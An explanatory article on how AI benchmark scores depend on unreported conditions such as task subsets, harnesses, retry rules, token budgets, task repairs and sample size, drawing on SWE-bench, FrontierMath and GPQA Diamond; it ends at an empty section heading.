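# What AI Benchmark Reports Leave Out: Subsets, Sample Sizes, Retries, Harnesses and the Comparability of Scores

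## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. AI companies run each new model on several benchmarks and publish the results, usually as the percentage of tasks solved. Researchers, customers and governments use these results to compare models and to judge how fast the field is progressing. Some benchmarks resemble written exams. Others, called agentic benchmarks, give the model a task to do on a computer, such as fixing a bug in a program, which may take dozens of steps.

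The percentage depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. Evaluators choose which tasks to run and how many times, how much text the model may write, which tools it gets and what counts as a correct answer. Developers have no settled convention for publishing these choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency in January 2026, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Two scores under one benchmark name may therefore come from rather different tests, and readers can't tell from the scores alone.

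### One coding task from start to finish

The coding benchmark SWE-bench illustrates most of these parts. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from GitHub, where programmers share code, report bugs ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented the resulting 500-task version, which became a standard entry in release announcements.

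*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) uses one of the 500 problems as an example. The problem is a bug in sympy, a Python library for algebra. The human screeners estimated that it would take under 15 minutes to fix, and the actual repair changed five lines. The model receives sympy's code as it stood before the repair and the text of the bug report. It does not receive the human repair or the tests that decide whether its own repair works.

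The evaluator first decides which tasks to include in the test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

The next component is the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools, manages its context, handles errors and decides when to stop. Epoch AI's harness starts with a prompt containing the bug report, the location of the code, the available tools and the amount of text the model may use. The prompt also tells the model to leave the project's tests alone. This instruction matters because the grader uses those tests, so a model that renamed a function while tidying the code could produce a sound repair and still fail.

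The model opens files through the harness. It writes a command, the harness executes it and the output goes into the next prompt. Epoch AI gives the model a command line and two editing tools. *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, from the open evaluation package EvalScope, has the model explore the code with commands, edit the files and then print its changes after a fixed marker phrase. All this happens inside a container, a sealed-off working copy of a computer system. Epoch AI cuts the container's network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human repair.

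During a run, a model may format a command badly or start one that never finishes. The mini-swe-agent harness, which is deliberately minimal, then adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on cost or steps.

Many evaluators also set a token budget, a limit on how much text, counted in tokens (word fragments), a model may read and write on one task. Budgets have to be large because a model may reread the same text many times. Mini-swe-agent, for example, keeps what its page on PyPI, the Python package index, calls a "completely linear history": it adds each step to the messages and sends the model all of them again at the next step. At 1,000 new tokens a step, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps. Most of that is repeated text that the model's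 servers can cache, so Epoch AI counts cached tokens separately and allows 20 million of them and 2 million others. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit whatever it has.

A grader then decides whether the answer is correct. A grader can be a test program, a person or a second model. Here it is a program that applies the model's changes, then runs the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that passed before. Every test has to pass, so a repair that fixes the bug but breaks an old function gets no credit.

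One try at one task is an attempt, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a "trial". One pass of the model through all the tasks is a run. Since a model's output varies between attempts, careful evaluators average several runs. Evaluators differ in how they handle crashes and other technical errors. *When Agents Fail* (2026) averaged four repetitions and kept every scheduled attempt in the denominator, so an attempt that crashed lowered the score. Epoch AI normally clears technical errors before it reports a score in its public results.

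### The score as a function of its conditions

The scoring rule in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), another coding benchmark, is about as simple as such rules get: each task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the score is the plain average. With repeated runs, and with the conditions written out, that becomes

S(M, H, T, n, k, b, E, G) = (1 / (n × |T|)) × Σ r(t, i)

where |T| is the number of tasks, r(t, i) is the grade for task t in run i, and the sum covers every task and every run. On SWE-bench the grade is either 0 or 1. The conditions are:

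- M, the model, with its version and settings.
- H, the harness.
- T, the subset: the part of the benchmark's tasks that the evaluator ran and counted.
- n, the number of runs.
- k, the number of attempts at each task within a run. The usual labels are pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts.
- b, the token budget, along with any limit on steps, time or money.
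- E, the execution environment: the container or virtual machine, its hardware and its network access.
- G, the grader.

Increasing the number of runs makes the average steadier but does not change the value it settles on. A change in any of the other seven components can change that value.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter formula, in which the score depends only on the model and the harness. That suits the paper's argument, but it combines the step limit, the container and the retry policy in a single variable, even though an evaluator can change each separately. The conditions also affect one another. For example, a harness that summarises old steps makes the same token budget last longer.

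Zhang and colleagues describe the standard practice as reporting one number for each pair of model and benchmark. That pair leaves out five of the eight conditions and only partly fixes the other three. It mostly fixes M, although *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) notes that providers sometimes redirect a model name to a newer model without notice. It fixes T and G only loosely, because the benchmark's name refers to a pool of tasks and a usual grader but doesn't specify which tasks the evaluator dropped or which version of the grader ran.

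Some headline scores do come with the name of the harness. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless harness. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 benchmark of 70 scientific computing tasks, lists a harness for every model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% with Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% with Codex. The chart doesn't show how many times each task was run, but 22.4% of 70 tasks is not a whole number, which suggests more than one run. All nine scores on the leaderboard are consistent with three runs of each task.

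Those are agent-system scores, which measure a model together with an engineered harness. A bare-model score is meant to reflect the model itself and comes from a test with a minimal harness or none. For the first SWE-bench results, which were bare-model scores, Jimenez and colleagues put the bug report and some of the project's files into a single prompt and asked for a patch. Bare-model scores also depend on test conditions. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a standard keyword search picked the files, and 4.8% when the prompt held exactly the files that the human repair had changed.

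The word "harness" has two meanings. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. OpenAI's 2024 announcement also used "evaluation harness" for testing software. A note that a developer used "the official harness" may therefore refer only to the grading software, without specifying what ran the agent.

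### Exam questions and agentic work

GPQA Diamond, a good example of the exam type, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's creators chose these questions from a larger set of 448, keeping those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

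Most parts of the formula are simple on a test like this. The harness is little more than a prompt template and a few settings, there is almost no execution environment, and the grader looks for a letter from A to D. But in a December 2025 newsletter post, Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond and found different prompt wordings and default temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's output) of 0, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature on one open model, gpt-oss, and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread. Developers' published scores also matched independent runs. So with current models, leaving out the description of the prompt probably does little harm on this sort of test.

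An exam question requires one response to one prompt, but an agentic test takes many steps, and the harness controls what the model sees at each one. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the harness holds a state s(t) at step t, which is the record of everything so far. It selects part of that record, c(s(t)), and passes it to the model. The model responds with an action, the environment returns a result, and the harness determines how much of the result enters the next state. The model has no information about earlier steps except what the harness passes to it, so a badly trimmed error message at step 12 of a SWE-bench task can change what the model does at every later step. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

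On some tasks, the result also depends on the machine that runs the commands. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. A model can give the correct commands for these jobs and still fail if the machine runs out of memory or time.

### Three readings of one number

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same agent score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of an agent that someone might deploy. They consider only the last reading well defined. That seems to describe current reporting correctly, but all three readings can be valid under the right conditions.

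The claim that model A is better at coding than model B because it scored 70% against 65% requires every condition except the model to be the same for both. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) states the main requirement, which is that a comparison between models is valid when the harness is fixed. A standard harness, applied unchanged to every model, meets it. Zhang and colleagues also accept a grid, in which every model runs under every harness and the analyst works out how much of the variation belongs to each. The grid takes more runs, but it can show that one model does better with one set of tools and its rival with another, which would not show up under a single standard harness. Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others, so a ranking under a standard harness strictly applies only to that harness. Epoch AI advises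 using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

Going from "better on these tasks" to "better at coding" requires a further inference. In guidance that ExecutiveGov summarised in February 2026, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two may differ, and they need different calculations.

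Benchmarks have long been used to judge progress in AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-transcription benchmark on which advanced AI failed to beat simple statistics, which helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, which set off the revival. To judge progress from a trend in scores, readers need test conditions that stay the same or a clear mark in the series where they change. Anthropic writes that models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. Models certainly improved in that year, but harnesses changed too, and the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from each.

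Epoch AI handled such a change openly. In February 2026 it rebuilt its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It gave the test a new version number, re-ran key models and removed the old results from the default chart. In July 2026 Scale Labs doubled the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models on *SWE Atlas*, its test of how well agents understand large codebases. It announced the change at the top of the page, but a newer model's lead over an older one may be partly due to the higher limit.

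A trend can also flatten because of how the benchmark is graded. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks. On one, ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie under a pass mark set at the median human's result. A reader who tracked only the pass rate would therefore conclude that progress had stopped.

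Someone choosing an agent to deploy has less need to separate the model's effect from the harness's, because they will use the two together. One objection to separating them for any purpose is that a score for the model alone describes nothing that exists if people only ever use combinations. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment but reply that anyone who ranks models is making a claim about the models. To rely on a combined score, a buyer has to run the same harness, with a similar budget and the same number of attempts, on work that resembles the test. Cost also matters. In Golev's tests of two models under three harnesses, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

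### Two faults that disclosure would not cure

Test questions can leak into training data, so a model may recall answers it should have to work out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated". A test can also measure the wrong thing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many patches that the automatic grader passes.

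A full list of test conditions would solve neither problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi distinguish leakage from omission: "Contamination explains levels; under-specification explains spread." The distinction is not quite this clear across models, because those trained on different data will have seen different amounts of the test, which also spreads their scores. It does hold for a single model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. If the model was the same, so was its training data, and leakage could not explain the gap. The two reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon with both of them and the benchmark's code, the researchers still could not decide which score to cite.

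## Subsets, exclusions and edited tasks

The task set, T in the formula, should be the easiest condition to report, because a list of task names describes it completely. But evaluators often run only part of a benchmark, and some edit the tasks first.

Cost is the usual reason for running fewer tasks. Even benchmarks smaller than the full SWE-bench have hundreds of tasks, such as WebArena, with 812 tasks on websites, and OSWorld, with 369 on a desktop computer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that running such sets with an agent harness costs thousands of dollars per model. They consider subsets a rational response to this cost and object only to "silent subsetting", where researchers run part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining how they chose the part.

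Other tasks are left out because they don't work. Epoch AI excluded 16 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mostly because their tests need internet access or because old project versions clash with their listed dependencies. Some models also can't attempt certain tasks. A text-only model can't answer questions about pictures, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, mentions that the longest version of MRCR, a long-text test, is too long for the other developers' models. Benchmark creators also keep some tasks private to stop the answers leaking into training data, so outsiders can usually use only the public part.

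Whether any of this biases the score depends on how the missing tasks differ from the rest. If f is the share of tasks missing, then

S(full) = (1 − f) × S(run) + f × S(missing)

and therefore

S(run) − S(full) = f × (S(run) − S(missing)).

The bias from leaving out tasks is the missing share multiplied by the gap in success rates between the tasks that ran and the tasks that didn't. A random subset has no such gap on average. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random 50 of the 500 tasks, is therefore unbiased and costs less to run, though its small size adds random error. Tasks that are left out because they are long, contain images or crash may well be harder or easier than the rest.

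### Bounds for the missing tasks

OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card* uses a "fixed subset of n=477" tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company had validated on its own infrastructure. The best result was 71%, from a version of o3 without refusal training. The report doesn't give a score for all 500 tasks, but it must lie between roughly 68%, if the model would fail all 23 omitted tasks, and 72%, if it would solve them all.

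Take an illustrative score of 70%. On 477 tasks that is 333.9 solved tasks (averaging over several tries produces fractions). If the model would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its full-set score is 333.9/500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, the score is 356.9/500, or 71.4%. In general the lower bound is S × (1 − f), the upper bound is that plus f, and so the width of the range is simply the share of tasks missing:

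| Tasks run, of 500 | Share missing | Lowest full-set score | Highest full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 489 | 2.2% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| 484 | 3.2% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| 477 | 4.6% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| 450 | 10% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 20% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| 250 | 50% | 35.0% | 85.0% |

For a 50-task subset, the range is 7% to 97%. That is too wide to be useful, so a reader has to rely on the tasks having been chosen at random.

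OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published the same month as the o3 report, handled the same problem well. It listed the 23 omitted tasks by name and reported that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if they all counted as failures. OpenAI did not print the upper bound, which is 56.7% if they all counted as successes.

The true score is probably much closer to the reported score than to either bound. Epoch AI calculated that its own 16 exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but dropping them would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points. At least one model on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so those 11 were not impossible. OpenAI's 23 exclusions may be less typical, since seven come from matplotlib, a plotting library, and only two from Django, a web framework, but this doesn't show whether they are harder.

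The bounds matter most when scores are close. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's developer-reported score used 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's used 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Suppose one model scores 70% on 477 tasks and another scores 71% on all 500. Since 71% lies within the first model's possible range on the full set, readers can't tell from these scores which model would do better on it. A rival at 75% would score higher even if the first model solved all 23 missing tasks. If both models ran the same 477 tasks, readers can compare them directly on those tasks.

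### Crashes that depend on the model

An exclusion list fixed before the test removes the same tasks for every model, but dropping whatever crashes during the test removes different tasks for each one. An attempt may crash because the model started a process that used up the memory, or because it worked for so long that the connection timed out. Harder tasks tend to produce longer attempts, so dropping crashes can remove hard tasks.

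A similar problem arises when evaluators drop individual attempts. For models older than o3-mini, OpenAI gave the model five tries at each SWE-bench task and averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty patch. If all five patches were empty, the task counted as failed. Suppose two tries produce nothing, two produce a working repair and one produces a faulty one. OpenAI's rule gives 2/3, or 67%, whereas counting every try gives 2/5, or 40%. For o3 and o4-mini, the company used another harness and averaged four tries, and it reports that errors made little difference there. If the older rule affected the comparison, it favored the older models.

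Counting every crash as a failure has the opposite fault, because the model then loses points for a bad server. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, reports that network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025. Nearly all such cases count as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved one of the other 40, but readers can judge this only because Epoch AI published the number of errors.

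Epoch AI found a better solution for another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The hosting company's servers failed often, so Epoch AI drew 100 problems at random from the easier tiers and retried each one until the run completed. The smaller sample gives the score a larger standard error, but the crashes don't bias it.

### Repairing a task

An evaluator who finds a broken task can also fix it. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, published with the company's 2026 model, lists repairs to the tests of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. The human reference solution failed in three of them, and the other two needed internet access that Meta's machines did not provide. Meta also changed one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task because its grading script could not install the right version of a software library on machines without a GPU.

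One of the repaired tasks, astropy-7606, is also on OpenAI's list of 23 omitted tasks. Whether an evaluator leaves, omits or repairs broken tasks has a small effect on the score. A model that solves 350 of the 495 tasks Meta left unchanged scores 70.0% if the five broken tasks stay in as failures, 70.7% if the evaluator omits them, and up to 71.0% if the evaluator repairs them.

A repair is clearly justified when the reference solution fails the test, because the test is rejecting correct work. After the repair, the evaluator should check that the reference solution passes and that wrong solutions still fail. Meta's Terminal-Bench repair looks low-risk by this standard, because it changed how the script installs its libraries without changing the check. Loosening a test's requirements is riskier because it can let wrong answers pass.

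Even a correct repair can make a comparison unfair. Evaluators have most reason to look for faults in the tasks their own model failed, and repairs found that way can only raise its score. Other developers may also have tested their models on the unrepaired version. Meta took most rival coding scores from the developers' own reports. It says it followed Gemini 3.1 Pro's method for three of the repairs, but doesn't say whether the other developers made them. Because Meta named the five repaired tasks, out of 500, readers can tell that the repairs account for at most one percentage point.

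Epoch AI went further in January 2026, when it found errors in two of the 48 private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One error was in the grader, so Epoch re-graded the models' existing answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch corrected the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. It then adjusted the scores and raised the version number. The 10% cut-off was slightly unfair to weaker models, which could not gain the 2.1 percentage points available from the corrected problem.

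### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Repairing a benchmark makes sense when only a few of its tasks are broken. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had too many faults, so it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks audited.

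Most of the faults were tests that required something the task description did not. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, one pylint task's tests fail any fix that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what was described. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

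The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with, and the audit did not cover the other 362. That 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit was also a poor way to find overly lenient tests, because models are less likely to fail tasks that have them.

OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human to solve". If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But by September 2026 Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, had scored Claude Opus 5 at 97%, so it passed at least 67 of them. Either many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the models had information that was missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI has evidence for the second explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them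 it used knowledge of Django's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public split are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. This audit did look for lenient tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the tasks. Faults can therefore raise or lower scores on SWE-bench Pro, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% would not give the maximum possible score. That subtraction gives about 70%, and the best models had already reached 80.3%.

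### Versions, splits and scoring rules

Even a report of a complete run can leave unclear which task set was used, because several sets may share a name. Besides the original set and Verified, the SWE-bench website lists a cheaper set of 300 tasks called Lite, a set of 300 in other programming languages and a set of 480 with images. SWE-bench Pro draws on both public and private code. Meta specifies that it ran the public set, while Google says it reports "full results" without naming a split.

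The same two documents differ on other benchmarks. Meta used Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Google used 2.1. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Meta ran the 120 public tasks, while Google cites results that the organisation behind the test verified on a semi-private set. Scores on public tasks deserve somewhat less trust because the tasks may have leaked into training data. Both companies disclosed these choices in their methodology notes, but a chart labelled only "ARC-AGI-2" would not show which set was used.

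A benchmark can also be scored strictly, with credit only for finished tasks, or partially, with credit for steps along the way. In one cyberattack exercise in OpenAI's o3 report, no model completed the attack without help, so every model's strict score was zero. Yet o4-mini reached every milestone OpenAI tracked and failed only at the last step. The same report gives o4-mini 24% on PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate 20 research papers and splits the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. The model could have earned that score without fully replicating any paper, though a reader used to strict scoring might take it to mean about five replicated papers.

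### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a changed task set concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original, very hard math problems. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% when it unveiled o3 on 20 December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rivals scored around 2%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI ran its own test of the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

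Epoch AI said its result may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing during the test, or ran different problems. OpenAI's result came from a November 2024 version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI's came from a February 2025 version with 290.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If those 180 were all among the later 290, and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%. The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 differed from the version tested in December.

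In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone from Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%. Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant, and suggested some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, harness and majority voting over many answers. The lower score roughly matches Epoch AI's own result, which suggests that most of the gap between that result and the headline score came from test conditions not stated alongside the headline score.

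Some people were also suspicious because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and can see the solutions to all but 50. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain the gap well, because OpenAI also made the version of o3 that scored about 10%.

FrontierMath scores are now far higher, but the set of problems has changed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an undated estimate from the GPT-5 period, pooled over 100 runs of various models and concluded that even together they would probably solve less than 70% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. Claude Fable 5 scored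 87% on the main tiers of this version and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Models had certainly improved, but part of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Saturated here means that at least one model has solved each problem at least once, a weaker result than one model scoring 100% in a single run. Epoch AI has since used the FrontierMath name for a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes its 68 problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős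 posed and which were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, whereas Tier 4 asks only for a final answer, so scores on the new test can't be treated as a continuation of Tier 4 scores.

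## Sample size, repeated runs and error bars

Two evaluators who run the same tasks under the same conditions will usually get different scores, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Scores also depend on which tasks the benchmark's creators happened to collect, since others would have been just as suitable. Error bars show how far chance could have moved a score. Most papers leave them out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

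### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model can solve a share p of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator picks n of them at random. Each grade is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent grades add up, so the number of solved tasks has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides its variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of the result:

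SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score in its place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the approximation holds, intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Tasks | Score | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
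|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 7.3 points | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 198 | 77% | 3.0 points | 71.1% to 82.9% | 70.7% to 82.3% |
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% | 76.3% to 83.3% |
| 30 | 100% | 0 points | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The simple interval is about plus or minus 14 points for 30 tasks, 6 points for 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) and 3.5 points for 500 (the size of SWE-bench Verified). Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

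### Small benchmarks and extreme scores

The simple formula fails in the last row of the table. It gives a model that solves all 30 tasks a standard error of zero, even though 30 tasks can't prove that the model never fails. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few tasks, or with a true success rate near 0 or 100%, the distribution of the average is lopsided and the approximation is poor.

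Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *AgentCIScope* (2026) writes out as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

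This moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and gives the interval some width even when the score is 0% or 100%. However, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. Another common method, the bootstrap, resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average moves. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable for small tests, as did Arawjo, whose software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

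Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller offers the formula for evaluations with many questions, and they agree that it works for thousands. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the formula's interval and the Wilson interval differ by about 0.2 points at each end, which hardly matters. For the same score on 30 tasks, they differ by 3 or 4 points. The Wilson interval takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to use it everywhere. It is most useful when a model solves nothing, because a score of 0 out of 30 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%.

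### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

The variance of a score has one part that comes from the choice of tasks and another that comes from how the model happens to answer. For K runs of every task, Miller gives

Var(score) = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n.

The between-task variance measures how much the model's true success rate differs between tasks. The within-task variance measures how much its grade changes over repeated attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With a single run, the two add up to p(1 − p), so the simple formula includes both.

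In Miller's illustration, the model's success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. A second run of every task then cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so 30 tasks can never give a more precise score than 90 tasks run once. Repeated runs improve the estimate of the model's success rate on those 30 tasks but provide no information about other tasks.

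A common mistake is to treat 10 runs of 30 tasks as 300 independent results. In this illustration, that would give a standard error of 2.9 points instead of the correct 5.8.

With real agents, more runs may help even less. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts at each task per session. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight attempts, solved 10 in all eight, and had mixed results on the other 35. Within-task variance was 34% of the total. By Miller's formula, the 95% interval for similar tasks in general is about plus or minus 6 points after four runs, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 5.6. The two sessions' scores, 20.1% and 18.9%, differ by much less than this because both sessions used the same tasks.

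### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Whether the error bar should include between-task variance depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from within-task variance, so enough repeated runs can make it arbitrarily small. The error in generalized accuracy also includes between-task variance.

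The distinction can change the result of a comparison. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the document, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction also helps explain a complaint in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which calls Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals incorrect because they count only run-to-run noise. The intervals are reasonable for the benchmark's particular tasks, but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general, which is how most readers would interpret the score.

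Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the shape of that curve from the data. The fitted curve represents the wider class of questions, and averaging the probability of a correct answer over it gives the generalized accuracy.

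They tested this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The estimates were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method also separates the two variances for each part of a benchmark. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to each question were more consistent across runs, but their success varied more between questions. More runs would therefore help more on the logic questions, and more questions would help more on the table problems.

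The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and may be too narrow if the bell curve fits badly. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates on GAIA, a test of general assistants, clustered at the two extremes. All these methods also assume that the benchmark's items resemble a random sample of a wider class. GPQA Diamond's questions are a filtered selection, so it isn't obvious which wider class they represent, and no error bar accounts for that.

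### Run-to-run variation in agent tests

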